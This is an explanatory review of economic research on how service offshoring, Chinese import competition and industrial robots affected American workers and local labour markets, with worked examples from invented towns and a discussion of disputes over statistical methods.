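Liu and Trefler (2011), in *A Sorted Tale of Globalization*, studied how trade in services with China and India affected workers. They used the government's household survey, which interviews some of the same people in March of two consecutive years, to see who had changed occupation, lost work or taken a pay cut in between. They matched each occupation to the corresponding kind of service import, so a rise in imported computer services counted as competition for programmers. Their data run from 1996 to 2007, which covers the whole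 outsourcing scare.

They estimate that ten years of rising service imports from the two countries had these effects on workers in exposed occupations:

- Moves to a lower-paying occupation became 17% more common, and moves to a higher-paying one 4% more common.
- The chance of moving into unemployment rose by 0.9 percentage points.
- Workers who stayed in their occupation earned 2.3% less.

They call the effect on unemployment large and the effect on the earnings of people who stayed tiny. In an earlier version of the work, about 24% of private-sector workers were in exposed occupations. There were a little over 100 million private-sector workers, so 0.9 points of the exposed group comes to roughly 200,000 to 250,000 people. That is a lot of unemployment, but too little to notice in a national total of 138 million jobs. People who left exposed occupations and became unemployed were out of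 work for 15 to 17 weeks on average.

The effect of changing occupation on workers' pay is less clear. Those who moved down went to occupations that paid about 22% less for workers with the same education and experience, but their own pay fell by only about 14%. They may already have been earning less than their colleagues, or have been better suited to the new job than the average person in it. Liu and Trefler cannot tell from their data whether people sort themselves into occupations by abilities that the survey doesn't record, so they give two estimates. If people who switch are no different from people who stay, a move down lowered annual earnings by 13.9% and a move up raised them by 12.1%. If people do sort themselves this way, the switches that trade caused had no statistically significant effect on earnings.

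These estimates are much gloomier than the pair's earlier ones in *Much Ado About Nothing* (Liu and Trefler, 2008). That paper counted the services American firms sold to China and India as well as those they bought, and found a small net benefit. If trade kept growing for nine years at the pace of the busiest categories, exposed workers would earn 1.5% more and spend 0.1% less time unemployed. Liu and Trefler later wrote that the 2011 results superseded their earlier conclusions about imports. The newer paper separates moves up from moves down, which can cancel out when counted together.

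The 2008 paper still has useful figures on how little trade was involved. American purchases of services from independent firms in China and India grew by only about 2% a year from 1996 to 2005, because telecommunications payments fell. Purchases of computer and information services grew by nearly 50% a year, but from a very low base. American sales of services to the two countries grew by about 12% a year.

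Mary Amiti and Shang-Jin Wei had studied the same question by industry instead of by worker, comparing changes in employment across American manufacturing industries between 1992 and 2000 with how much each industry offshored. Liu and Trefler report that Amiti and Wei found service imports lowered the demand for labour only slightly. Amiti and Wei's data end before the scare began and leave out the service industries, where most office jobs are. Industry data also don't show when a worker lost a job in one firm and found a worse one in another.

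### Routine jobs and the cost of switching

Ebenstein, Harrison and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the Impact of Trade and Offshoring on American Workers*, found larger losses by measuring how exposed each occupation was to foreign competition across all industries. Most earlier work had looked at whether a worker's industry faced foreign competition. But a bookkeeper who loses a factory job can apply to a restaurant chain, and the extra applicants hold down pay for bookkeepers there too. Using wage data on more than 3.4 million workers from 1984 to 2002, they found that an occupation's exposure had a clear effect on wages, while an industry's exposure had no significant effect.

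The losses were largest in routine work. Their index of how routine an occupation is uses five ratings of its tasks:

$$\text{routineness} = \frac{\text{routine mental} + \text{routine manual}}{\text{routine mental} + \text{routine manual} + \text{planning} + \text{coordination} + \text{maths}}$$

A job that scores 8 on both routine ratings and 2 on each of the others has a routine share of $16/22 = 0.73$. For routine workers, a 10-point rise in an occupation's exposure to jobs that American multinationals held in low-wage countries was associated with a 0.7% fall in real wages over the whole period and a 2.0% fall between 1997 and 2002. Competition from imported goods reduced wages more. Workers whom trade pushed out of their occupation lost 12 to 17 percentage points of real wages.

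Ebenstein and colleagues find much worse outcomes for people who switch than Liu and Trefler do after allowing for sorting. The difference may come from the kinds of jobs people left, since many of those switching in the period Ebenstein and colleagues study were leaving factories. Liu and Trefler cite research suggesting that well-paid factory occupations pay a premium to whoever holds the job, while well-paid service occupations pay for skills that workers take with them. If so, a laid-off machine operator loses the premium for good, while a laid-off programmer keeps most of the skills that made the old job pay well. Losing an office job to India would then do less lasting harm than losing a factory job to China.

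Ebenstein and colleagues caution that they cannot fully separate the effects of offshoring from those of computers, even though they control for computer use, investment and productivity in each industry. Routine tasks are easy both to send abroad and to automate, so occupations affected by offshoring are usually affected by computers as well.

### Companies with operations abroad

Much of the anger in 2004 was directed at companies because people assumed that each job created abroad replaced one at home. The raw figures don't support this. Oldenski counted 1,345 American multinationals that added workers abroad between 2009 and 2014, and 72% of them also added workers at home, compared with 58% of the 908 that cut jobs abroad. But a company with a popular product hires everywhere, so these figures don't show that foreign hiring increased hiring at home. They also count companies, not jobs.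 The share of multinationals' workers outside the United States rose from about 25% in 1997 to about 35% in 2016.

In *The Labor Market Effects of Offshoring by U.S. Multinational Firms*, Kovak, Oldenski and Sly (2017) used tax treaties that stop two countries from taxing the same profits to study what happens when foreign operations become cheaper and nothing else about the business changes. Between 1987 and 2007, the United States signed new treaties with countries that held 23% of American multinationals' foreign jobs. Costs fell for companies that already operated in those countries but not for others, and employment at the two groups had followed similar trends before the treaties.

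In the version that Kovak and colleagues published in 2021, a 10% rise in a company's foreign employment led to a 1.3% rise in its American employment. A company with 10,000 workers at home and 2,000 abroad that hired 200 more abroad would therefore add about 130 at home. This is the productivity effect inside a single company, which needs more designers, managers and sales staff in the United States as its sales grow. The new jobs may not go to the workers whose tasks moved abroad, or be in the same places.

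When a multinational split its production into stages across countries, employment fell at purely domestic American firms in the same industry, probably because the multinational stopped buying parts from them. Multinationals that opened new foreign operations added fewer jobs at home than those that expanded existing ones.

A 2018 draft of the paper, in which the gain at the parent company was still 1.8%, put the gain for the whole industry at less than a tenth of that, or under 0.18%. The draft cites an estimate that multinationals employ about a fifth of American workers. If they made up a fifth of each industry and employment at other firms had not changed, the industry would have gained about 0.36%. Other firms may therefore have lost at least half as many jobs as the multinationals gained.

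The result applies only to industries that make highly specialised products, because the treaties had no clear effect on foreign hiring in other industries. It also leaves out contracts with independent suppliers, such as an American bank paying an Indian company to run its help desk. These contracts were a large part of what people feared in the 2000s, but Oldenski notes that they are very hard to observe because American firms have to report only what they produce themselves. Firms that contract out can also cut prices and expand, so Oldenski expects similar effects, but there is much less evidence on such contracts.

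### What fast internet did to local jobs

The internet made more than offshoring possible. Two studies of the arrival of broadband measure its whole effect on local workers, including any new work it created.

In *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (2015), Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad studied the Norwegian government's extension of broadband across the country in the 2000s. Limited funding meant that some municipalities got it years before others, so the researchers could compare similar firms and workers with and without access. Broadband raised the wages and productivity of skilled workers and left unskilled workers worse off. It seems to have helped people whose jobs involve analysis and problem-solving, and to have replaced some of the routine tasks that less educated people did.

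Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen found broader gains in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019). New undersea cables reached the African coast at different times, and only places near the existing land network could benefit right away. Across 12 countries, employment rates rose in the connected places compared with the others, with little sign that other areas had lost jobs as a result. Most of the growth was in skilled occupations, but less educated people gained work too. More firms opened in some countries, and firms in some countries became more productive or exported more.

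Norway is a better guide to the United States than African economies are, because its firms already had computers and many highly paid office staff when broadband arrived. African economies had far fewer clerical jobs for the internet to replace. The Norwegian result also fits American occupation figures for 2013 to 2018, when routine office and sales jobs barely grew while professional work expanded.

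## Import competition from China

Factory workers who competed with Chinese goods fared worse than office workers who competed with service imports, partly because so many of the factory workers lived in the same places. By 2010, a smaller share of people in those places had jobs than in otherwise similar places. By 2019, employers there had added more than enough jobs to replace the lost ones, but the new jobs mostly went to other people and paid less.

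### A furniture town and a university town

Imagine two commuting zones, each with 100,000 workers and 150,000 people of working age. The furniture town has 2% of the country's furniture workers and 1% of its toy workers. The university town has little industry apart from a few firms with 0.5% of the country's instrument makers. Over ten years, imports from China grow by $10 billion in furniture, $5 billion in toys and $10 billion in instruments. The exposure formula from the first section assigns these imports to the two towns:

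| | Furniture town | University town |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 2% × $10 billion = $200 million | 0 |
| Toys | 1% × $5 billion = $50 million | 0 |
| Instruments | 0 | 0.5% × $10 billion = $50 million |
| Total per worker | $2,500 | $500 |

The gap of $2,000 per worker is large but plausible. Autor and colleagues calculate that exposure in the median zone grew by $890 per worker in the 1990s and at a rate of $2,110 per decade from 2000 to 2007. Zones at the 75th percentile had about twice the exposure of zones at the 25th. Among the 40 largest zones, San Jose and Providence were the most exposed, and Washington, New Orleans and Orlando the least.

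Some of the gap between the two towns may come from American demand, so Autor and colleagues use only the part of exposure that their instrument, Chinese sales to eight other rich countries, predicts. They build the instrument from each zone's mix of industries ten years earlier, in case its factories had already begun to shrink in anticipation of Chinese competition. They then estimate

$$\Delta m_i = \gamma + \beta \times \text{predicted exposure}_i + \text{controls}_i + e_i$$

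Here $\Delta m_i$ is the ten-year change in the percentage of zone $i$'s working-age residents who have factory jobs, and $\beta$ is the effect of an extra $1,000 of imports per worker. The controls include the zone's region, its initial share of manufacturing and the education of its residents. $\gamma$ is the change common to all 722 zones in a period, so $\beta$ measures only the effect on a zone relative to other zones.

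### Jobs, wages and disability payments

The middle column of this table gives the per-decade estimates for 1990 to 2007. The last column applies them to the $2,000 gap between the two invented towns.

| Outcome | Effect of $1,000 of imports per worker | Furniture town compared with university town |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age people in factory jobs | −0.60 points | 1,800 fewer |
| Working-age people in other jobs | −0.18 points | 530 fewer |
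| Employment rate | −0.77 points | 2,300 fewer people in work |
| Unemployed | +0.22 points | 660 more |
| Neither working nor looking | +0.55 points | 1,700 more |
| On federal disability insurance | +0.08 points | 230 more |
| Average weekly pay | −0.8% | 1.5% lower |
| Household wage income per working-age adult | −$549 a year | $1,100 lower |

Other employers did not make up for the lost factory jobs. Employment outside factories also fell slightly, though the drop could be due to chance. Autor and colleagues found no clear sign that people moved away, but their population estimates are imprecise. The employment rate fell by 1.11 percentage points among people who had never attended college and by 0.42 points among those who had.

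Only about a quarter of the extra people without work counted as unemployed, because the rest had stopped looking. The unemployment rate therefore leaves out most of them, which is one reason the low rate in 2019 is weak evidence of how trade affected jobs.

About one in ten of those who lost work went onto disability insurance, which most recipients keep until they retire or die. For each $1,000 of imports per worker, disability payments rose by $8.40 per resident, while payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition, rose by 23 cents. Extra Social Security and welfare income replaced only about $17 of the $549 in wages that households lost for each working-age adult.

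Average pay fell outside factories but not inside them. Laid-off workers compete for jobs in shops and restaurants, and families with less money spend less there. Average pay may understate the fall because low-paid workers who lose their jobs drop out of the average, as in the five-worker example from the first section. This may be why factory pay seems to hold up.

### Testing whether China was the cause

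Factory employment in zones more exposed to Chinese competition began to decline relative to other zones when the imports arrived. Autor and colleagues checked whether the decline had started earlier by comparing each zone's exposure after 1990 with its factory employment record in earlier decades. In the 1970s, zones that would later face more Chinese competition did better than other zones, and in the 1980s there was no clear difference.

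No single group of products explains the result. Leaving out clothing, footwear and textiles reduces the effect on factory jobs from 0.60 points to 0.51. Leaving out computers raises it to 0.68, probably because growing demand for computers in every rich country at once hid some of the harm. Leaving out steel, glass and cement, which the housing boom affected, changes almost nothing.

The estimate depends much more on the instrument. Comparing exposed and unexposed zones directly, with the same controls, gives an effect of only 0.17 points, less than a third of the main estimate. Autor and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the gap to errors in measuring local employment and the rest to American demand, which raises imports and factory jobs together. They also tried a method without the instrument, which compares how much China and the United States sell to the same foreign countries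 so that changes in those countries' demand cancel out. Exposed zones again lost factory jobs, but the effect was 0.29 points on a roughly comparable scale, about half the main estimate, so the evidence for a loss is stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

Autor and colleagues also tested whether offshoring reduced factory employment. After accounting for Chinese imports, they found that zones with many offshorable occupations did not lose more factory jobs than other zones, but zones with many routine jobs did. This suggests that computers also eliminated some factory jobs.

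### After the surge ended

Chinese competition with American factories stopped increasing after 2010. China supplied 23.4% of American manufactured imports in 2010 and 23.6% in 2018, according to a 2021 paper by Autor and colleagues. Some Chinese production moved to Vietnam and its neighbours, but the share supplied by Bangladesh and the poorer countries of Southeast Asia rose only from 2.6% to 3.8%. Any later effects therefore had to come from slow adjustment to the earlier growth in imports.

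The 2021 paper measures exposure slightly differently, as the growth of Chinese imports relative to total American purchases of each product, and repeats the comparison for every year up to 2019. Factory employment in exposed zones kept falling relative to other zones well after 2010. Over the whole period, the estimates imply that Chinese competition lowered the share of working-age people in factory jobs by 1.54 percentage points and the overall employment rate by 86% of that amount.

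Those 1.54 points would be 55% of the actual national decline, but that comparison assumes that relative losses add up to a national loss. In a published comment on the paper, Bertrand (2021) discussed how much of the overall decline China explains. She added that her point did not weaken the evidence that some communities suffered for a long time.

Cheaper goods offset part of the harm. Even using generous estimates of how much trade with China lowered prices, Autor and colleagues calculate that average real income fell in a substantial share of zones, although they accept that the country as a whole gained a little. Hanson told the Brookings Institution, which published the paper, that nothing in it contradicted the idea that free trade raises gross domestic product. He was concerned with how to keep trade from creating pockets of hardship.

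The losses were worse in zones with fewer graduates and a narrower range of industries. Japanese exports of cars and other durable goods grew rapidly between 1975 and 1985, but other researchers found no effect on employment rates in exposed American zones. The zones that faced the East Asian export booms of those years had higher incomes, more graduates and more patents than the zones later exposed to Chinese imports. These advantages may have helped them adjust, although the Japanese surge was also in different products.

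Import competition from China was one of several shocks that did lasting damage to local employment. Employment rates in coal-mining areas were still low more than 25 years after the industry began to shrink in 1980. Areas that the Great Recession hit hard had lower employment rates ten years after it ended. Autor and colleagues find the same pattern for Chinese imports, but on a larger scale.

### Places recovered before workers did

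*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) follows individual workers to see whether the people who lost jobs in a town are the same people who later found jobs there, which statistics about a town cannot show. The study uses the pay records that employers in 43 states file for unemployment insurance, linked to census and tax data for 2000 to 2019. The missing states include Alabama, Arkansas and Mississippi, and the researchers also dropped the Silicon Valley zone because its high-wage job growth was so unusual.

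They report the effect of one standard deviation of extra exposure, relative to a zone with average exposure. A standard deviation measures the typical spread between zones. The first three rows are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000.

| | 2000–2010 | 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs | −0.84 | −1.38 |
| Other jobs | +0.52 | +3.49 |
| All jobs | −0.32 | +2.11 |
| Employment rate (points) | −1.36 | −0.98 |

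By 2019, the loss of factory jobs equaled about one in seven factory workers. New service jobs replaced roughly 60% of the lost factory jobs in the first decade. After 2010, service jobs grew so fast that exposed zones ended up with more jobs than they would have had with average exposure.

More jobs and a lower employment rate can go together, as in the invented country of the first section, because the population grew too. Write $E$ for jobs and $P$ for working-age people, with the year as a subscript. The change in the employment rate splits into two parts:

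$$\frac{E_{19}}{P_{19}} - \frac{E_{00}}{P_{00}} = \frac{E_{19}-E_{00}}{P_{00}} + \left(\frac{E_{19}}{P_{19}} - \frac{E_{19}}{P_{00}}\right)$$

Suppose a zone has 100,000 working-age people and 75,000 jobs, and only imports change. The zone loses 1,380 factory jobs and gains 3,490 others, for a total of 77,110, so the first part of the formula is +2.11 points. If the working-age population also rises to 104,200, the second part is −3.11 points. The employment rate falls from 75% to 74%, even though the zone has 2,110 more jobs.

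These estimates differ a lot in reliability. The estimated loss of factory jobs is more than six times its standard error, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The estimated gain in total jobs is only about twice its standard error. The lower employment rate is statistically significant in 2010 but not in 2019, when the data are also consistent with a full recovery.

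The estimates of population growth are also uncertain. The 2021 paper, which allowed for more differences between zones, found that exposure led to a modest net outflow of people. The 2025 study found that the working-age population grew about 5% more for each standard deviation of exposure, or 3% more after adjusting for each zone's earlier population growth or age structure. Some of this growth, and some of the new service jobs that came with it, might have happened even without import competition.

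### Who took the new jobs

For each zone, the researchers sorted everyone by where they were in 2000 and in 2019. The table shows how much each kind of movement added to or subtracted from employment, as a percentage of the zone's original working-age population per standard deviation of exposure. A positive number in the row for departures means fewer people left.

| Movement between 2000 and 2019 | Factory jobs | Other jobs | All jobs |
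|---|---|---|---|
| Switches between factories and other local employers | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |
| People under 18 in 2000 who had a job by 2019 | −0.75 | +2.43 | +1.68 |
| Adults without a job in 2000 who had one by 2019 | −0.07 | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| Arrivals from jobs in other zones | −0.31 | −0.27 | −0.58 |
| Departures to jobs in other zones | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.29 |
| Workers who stopped working before 65 | −0.04 | −0.38 | −0.42 |
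| Workers who passed 64 | −0.15 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Total | −1.38 | +3.49 | +2.11 |

Laid-off factory workers did not move away or find work in other local industries on a large scale, as economists had expected them to. People in exposed zones became less likely to take a job elsewhere, perhaps because they lacked the money to move, had family nearby, or saw that possible destinations were struggling too. Moves from factories into other local jobs account for only 14% of the fall in factory employment and 6% of the growth in other work, according to NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition* (2025).

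More than half of the fall in factory employment came from young people who would otherwise have gone into factory work. An industry can therefore disappear without mass layoffs, because men without degrees who would once have joined a plant at 20, at decent pay, find no openings. Counts of displaced workers don't include these men.

The new jobs went mainly to people who were children in 2000 and to foreign-born adults taking their first American job. College graduates accounted for about nine-tenths of the net gain and women for almost three-quarters. Employment rose strongly among native-born Hispanic workers and among foreign-born workers, who were mostly Asian. Among white and Black workers, it ended about where it would have been without the extra exposure, or a little lower.

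Health care and education provided the largest share of the new jobs, followed by shops (mainly supermarkets and supercentres) and restaurants. Autor and colleagues suggest that factory workers who stayed in the area grew old, and that Social Security and Medicare then paid for local services, above all health care. Immigrants and recent graduates came to do the work. The researchers propose this explanation for further study and have not tested it.

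The replacement jobs paid less than the lost jobs. The researchers divided American earners into thirds by their pay in 2000 and adjusted the cutoffs only for inflation. More than 80% of the lost factory jobs were in the middle or top third, while 62% of the net gain in jobs was in the bottom third. Among workers without a degree, the number in the top third fell.

Industry mattered as well as skill. In 2000, 84% of factory workers were in industries that pay similar workers more than average, compared with 39% of other workers. This supports the previous section's explanation that laid-off factory workers lose a wage premium that came with the job.

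### The original factory workers

The researchers also followed everyone who had a factory job in 2000 until they passed 64. By 2010, the share of this group in work was about 1 percentage point lower for each standard deviation of exposure, but most of that gap had closed by 2019. Of every 10,000 such workers, about 120 fewer were still in a local factory and 160 fewer had a job in another zone, while about 250 more worked for another kind of local employer. Overall, roughly 30 fewer were in work.

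The original workers' pay recovered less than their employment did. Those who started in the bottom or middle third of earners became much less likely to reach the top third, and those in the middle also became more likely to drop to the bottom. Much of the middle earners' lost upward movement was among those who stayed in a local factory, so even people who kept factory work missed some raises. Workers who started in the top third had nearly caught up by 2019. In the working-paper version, Autor and colleagues conclude that the original workers did not fully recover their lost earnings, though most stayed in the labour market.

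Andreessen's claim that displaced workers find other jobs is therefore mostly right by 2019, at least for this group, but it took more than a decade and the jobs were often worse. The claim that a local economy replaces the jobs it loses also looks right. But the job growth behind the 2019 totals went largely to younger people and immigrants, which doesn't help a 50-year-old who lost a job at a furniture plant in 2003.

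### Did the jobs move to services sooner?

Nicholas Bloom, Kyle Handley, André Kurmann and Philip Luck used Census Bureau records of business establishments from 1997 to 2007 and found that Chinese competition moved jobs from manufacturing to services. According to Autor and colleagues' summary of the study, about 40% of the shift took place inside firms. For example, a company might close a factory in one zone and expand its service operations in another.

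This challenges the 2013 finding that nothing replaced the lost factory jobs. The 2025 estimates for the first decade fall in between, with service jobs offsetting about 60% of the loss, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out either no replacement or complete replacement. So how quickly service employment recovered is still in dispute.

Autor and colleagues reply that a firm can move into services without moving its workers there. If companies had commonly shifted factory staff into service roles, pay records would show those workers switching sector or zone, but few do. The firm survives and total employment may hold up, but it seems to hire different people for the new work.

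### The statistical design

The statistical dispute begins with how much independent evidence the 722 zones contain. Two towns that both make furniture face the same imports, so they are closer to one observation than two. Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel showed that the method can work even if the location of industries is far from random, but it needs the growth of Chinese exports across products to be unrelated to other shocks that hit the same industries. That requirement is the weak point described in the first section.

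That condition can't be proved, but if it holds, the places and industries that China would later hit hardest should not have been on a different path beforehand. Borusyak and his co-authors recommend checking this, and according to Autor and colleagues, the large majority of cases pass. Other researchers have developed better ways to calculate the margin of error when towns share industries. The 2021 paper applies several of these and reports that the main conclusions about regional employment hold.

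Clément de Chaisemartin and Ziteng Lei raised a different objection, which concerns zones that respond differently to the same imports. Suppose that each $1,000 of imports per worker costs the furniture town 0.5 points of factory employment but costs the university town only 0.1. With exposures of $2,500 and $500, the towns lose 1.25 and 0.05 points. The method divides the difference in losses by the difference in exposure:

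$$\frac{1.25 - 0.05}{2.5 - 0.5} = 0.60$$

The answer is larger than the true effect in either town. If the university town were more sensitive, the answer could be too small instead. Across hundreds of zones, the usual estimate can also fall outside the range of the effects it is supposed to average. De Chaisemartin and Lei's alternative estimate for factory jobs is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, though its margin of error is wide.

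The 2013 results are a partial answer to this objection. Their simplest estimates for the 1990s (0.89 points) and for 2000 to 2007 (0.72) are similar, which suggests that the effect does not change much over time. But the 2021 paper finds larger losses in zones with fewer graduates, so the effect does vary between places, as the objection requires. This is a good reason not to treat 0.60 as the loss in a typical town, but a weaker reason to doubt that there was a loss. The comparison could show a loss when no zone had been harmed only if Chinese imports had raised factory employment in the less exposed zones.

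### Germany and Japan

Imports from China also rose sharply in other rich countries. Exports to China grew only modestly from the United States and most large European economies, but Germany was an exception. The 2013 paper compares the United States with the eight countries it uses as its instrument, including Germany and Japan. The figures are in billions of 2007 dollars.

| | United States | Eight other rich countries |
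|---|---|---|
| Imports from China, 1991 | 26 | 28 |
| Imports from China, 2007 | 330 | 263 |
| Exports to China, 1992 | 10 | 27 |
| Exports to China, 2007 | 57 | 197 |
| Growth in imports per extra dollar of exports | $6.40 | $1.40 |

German factories make the cars and machine tools that China wanted as it industrialised. German regions that competed with Chinese goods lost jobs too, but regions that exported gained them, and the gains offset the losses. Switzerland also expanded its exports to China and had limited losses. Britain, like the United States, imported much more without exporting much more, and lost many more factory jobs.

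Germany's experience is consistent with the evidence on concentrated harm. Exports to China add to the national total of jobs, but they help a town exposed to import competition only if its own factories sell to China. A worker in a German toy town did not benefit when a machine-tool maker in another region was hiring. Researchers have also found local losses of factory jobs in Norway, Spain, France, Italy and Australia.

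In Japan, the regions that specialised in industries with fast-growing Chinese imports gained jobs. Many of those imports were parts, and Japan's exports were also expanding. A Japanese chair maker that buys cheap Chinese legs can cut its price and sell more chairs, while one that competes with finished Chinese chairs loses customers. Kozo Kiyota and co-authors estimate that in both Japan and South Korea, job gains in industries that used Chinese parts offset most of the losses in industries that competed with finished Chinese goods. They also found sizeable job gains from Chinese parts in Germany, but none in the United States, Britain or France.

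Philippe Aghion and co-authors found the same difference between firms in French company records. Competition from Chinese imports that resembled a firm's own products led it to cut jobs, while imports that resembled the materials it buys did not.

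## Industrial robots in American local labour markets

Between 1990 and 2007, places whose industries were quick to adopt robots lost jobs and pay relative to other places, as did towns exposed to Chinese imports. The losses were smaller than in those towns, and the evidence for them is weaker. Most of it comes from carmaking, and most estimates for the years after 2010 show the opposite effect.

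Acemoglu and Restrepo released the main study, *Robots and Jobs*, as a working paper in 2017, when the robot scare was near its height, and published a revised article in 2020. They changed the method between the two versions, and their preferred estimate of national job losses fell by about 40%.

### How many robots

American employers had about 0.4 industrial robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s, 0.7 in 2000 and 1.4 in the late 2000s. Carmakers used 38% of all industrial robots, electronics firms 15%, and makers of plastics and chemicals 10%.

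American industry added almost as many robots per worker between 2014 and 2020 as between 1993 and 2014. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2026) count 35 robots per 10,000 industrial workers in 1993, 149 in 2014 and 255 in 2020. *Robots and Jobs* takes most of its results from 1990 to 2007, before the robot scare.

### When a robot costs jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo put their task model into a formula. For a town that doesn't trade with other towns, and leaving out a very small effect of non-wage income, employment changes in proportion to

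$$\big[-(1-\alpha+\eta) + (1+\eta)\,\pi\big] \times \text{exposure to robots}$$

Here $\pi$ is the fraction of a task's cost that a robot saves, and $\alpha$ is the share of production costs that goes to tasks people or robots do, with the rest going to other capital. The parameter $\eta$ measures how steeply the price of robot services rises as employers buy more of them. The negative term is the displacement effect, and the term with $\pi$ is the productivity effect.

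Acemoglu and Restrepo use 0.67 for $\alpha$, 0.3 for $\pi$ and 0.79 for $\eta$. The bracket comes to $-1.12 + 0.54 = -0.58$, so robots reduce employment. For the productivity effect to outweigh the job losses, robots would have to cut the cost of a task by more than about 63%. The negative result is not independent evidence that robots destroy jobs, because Acemoglu and Restrepo chose $\eta$ to fit their own estimates of the losses.

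The model also predicts that machines that don't take over workers' tasks will raise employment and pay. This can be tested by checking whether robots affect jobs and pay differently from other investment.

### A car town and a town without factories

The published version measures a zone's exposure to robots like this:

$$\text{exposure} = \sum_{\text{industries}} \text{share of the zone's workers} \times \left(\frac{M_1 - M_0}{L} - g\,\frac{M_0}{L}\right)$$

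$M_0$ and $M_1$ are the numbers of robots in the industry at the start and end of the period, $L$ is its 1990 workforce in thousands, and $g$ is the growth of its output. The term with $g$ subtracts the robots that the industry would have bought just to produce more. If carmakers had 10 robots per thousand workers at the start and 60 at the end, and their output grew by 20%, the raw increase would be 50 and the adjustment would be $0.2 \times 10 = 2$, leaving 48. The adjustment seldom matters much, since the raw increase accounts for 96% of the differences between industries.

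This example uses invented numbers to compare two towns the size of the furniture town in the previous section, each with 100,000 workers and 150,000 people of working age. The car town has 10% of its workers in car plants and 5% in metal products. The other town's jobs are mainly in shops, hotels and a hospital.

| Industry | Robots added per thousand industry workers, adjusted | Car town: share of workers | Car town: exposure | Town without factories: exposure |
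|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmaking | 48 | 10% | 4.8 | 0 |
| Metal products | 8 | 5% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Everything else | 0 | 85% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 5.2 | 0 |

An exposure of 5.2 robots per thousand workers is high but realistic. Exposure rose by only 0.27 to 0.67 in much of the country, but by 5 to 10 in parts of the Rust Belt and Texas. Half of all zones had exposure between the levels of Omaha and Pittsburgh, which differed by about one robot per thousand workers. Detroit's exposure was about nine robots per thousand workers higher than West Palm Beach's.

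American firms may buy robots in response to their own problems, such as a union dispute or a local recession. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predict American exposure from robot adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were all ahead of the United States in adopting robots. They leave out Germany because it was so far ahead that its experience may not be very relevant to American industry. The prediction uses each zone's mix of industries in 1970, long before most robots arrived. One extra robot per thousand workers on the European measure was associated with about 1.15 extra on the American one.

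They then compare changes in jobs and pay across the 722 mainland commuting zones, allowing for differences in region, population, industry, routine work and Chinese imports. For pay, they compare workers of the same age, sex, race and education in different zones. This removes much of the distortion that arises when low-paid workers drop out of the figures.

### What the two versions found

Each effect in this table is for one more robot per thousand workers, roughly the national increase between 1993 and 2007.

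| | 2017 working paper | 2020 article |
|---|---|---|
| Robot measure | Robots added per worker | Robots added per worker, adjusted for industry growth |
| European comparison | 30th percentile of nine countries | Average of five countries |
| Employment rate, exposed zones relative to others | −0.37 points | −0.39 points |
| Hourly pay, exposed zones relative to others | −0.73% | −0.77% |
| Employment rate, whole country | −0.18 to −0.34 points | −0.20 points |
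| Hourly pay, whole country | −0.25% to −0.5% | −0.42% |

The local results hardly changed, but the national ones did, because they depend on how the model treats trade between zones. In 2017 Acemoglu and Restrepo preferred a figure of 0.34 points. They got 0.18 by counting only the jobs lost in the industries that use the most robots.

The 2020 local estimates imply that the employment rate in the invented car town would be $5.2 \times 0.39 = 2.0$ points lower than in the town without factories, or about 3,000 fewer people in work, and that hourly pay would be 4% lower. The car town would have 520 more robots, which works out to about six lost jobs per robot. The estimated national loss is smaller, at 3.3 jobs per robot, since cheaper cars help people elsewhere.

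The shock was small nationally because there were so few robots, as Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge. They estimate that Chinese imports cut local employment rates by about 1 percentage point over the same years, 2.5 times as much as robots did. The 0.2-point loss from robots is also small compared with the 1.5-point fall in the national prime-age employment rate between 2000 and 2007.

Zones that later adopted many robots had not been declining beforehand. From 1970 to 1990, employment and pay there followed much the same path as elsewhere.

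### Who lost

The losses fell mostly on workers who did routine manual work, such as machinists, assemblers, welders and material handlers. Employment fell more for men, who lost mainly factory jobs, than for women, who lost mainly jobs outside factories. Workers without a college degree lost more than graduates did. Among workers without a degree, pay fell for those up to the 85th percentile of earners, while among graduates only the bottom 15% clearly lost pay.

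Even people with a master's degree or a doctorate did not gain from industrial robots. This is unusual for a new technology, since computers generally raised demand for highly educated workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that robots don't make these workers more useful, and that these workers also lose local customers when factory families have less to spend.

About three-quarters of the people who lost work stopped looking for it, almost the same share as in towns exposed to Chinese imports, so most of the job losses would again not show up in the unemployment rate. House prices and rents fell, and there is weak evidence that some people moved away.

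Only about a third of the lost jobs were in factories, and the rest were in construction, shops and personal services. Brown's *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs*, an article from MIT's business school, gives Acemoglu's explanation, which is the same as for towns exposed to Chinese imports. Competition for local jobs rises and local spending falls.

The factory part of the estimate is plausible. About two of the six jobs lost per robot were in factories, and engineering studies suggest that a robot does the work of about three people. The losses outside factories are more surprising. In the 2013 estimates for Chinese imports, less than a quarter of the lost jobs were outside factories, and it isn't obvious why a town should lose so many more service jobs when a factory job is lost to a robot than when one is lost to imports. One possible reason is that car towns had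 other troubles in these years, so the estimate includes job losses that robots didn't cause.

### How much rests on the car industry

The share of a zone's workers in carmaking explains 67% of the differences in exposure between zones. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that the car industry has between 50% and 90% of the weight in the estimate, depending on the version.

The concentration was just as strong in later years. Altindag, El Cheikh Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, report that carmakers bought 81% of the new robots installed in the United States between 2004 and 2016. They calculate that the 19 industries provide about as much independent information as two would. The method needs many unrelated industry shocks to be reliable, so the usual margins of error may be too narrow.

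Acemoglu and Restrepo answer this objection well by estimating the effects of robots in carmaking and robots in all other industries separately. These checks use the European measure directly, and on that scale the main estimate is a loss of 0.45 points instead of 0.39. The estimated loss is 0.46 points for robots in carmaking and 0.37 points for robots in other industries. Both effects are clearly different from zero, and the difference between them is well within the margin of error.

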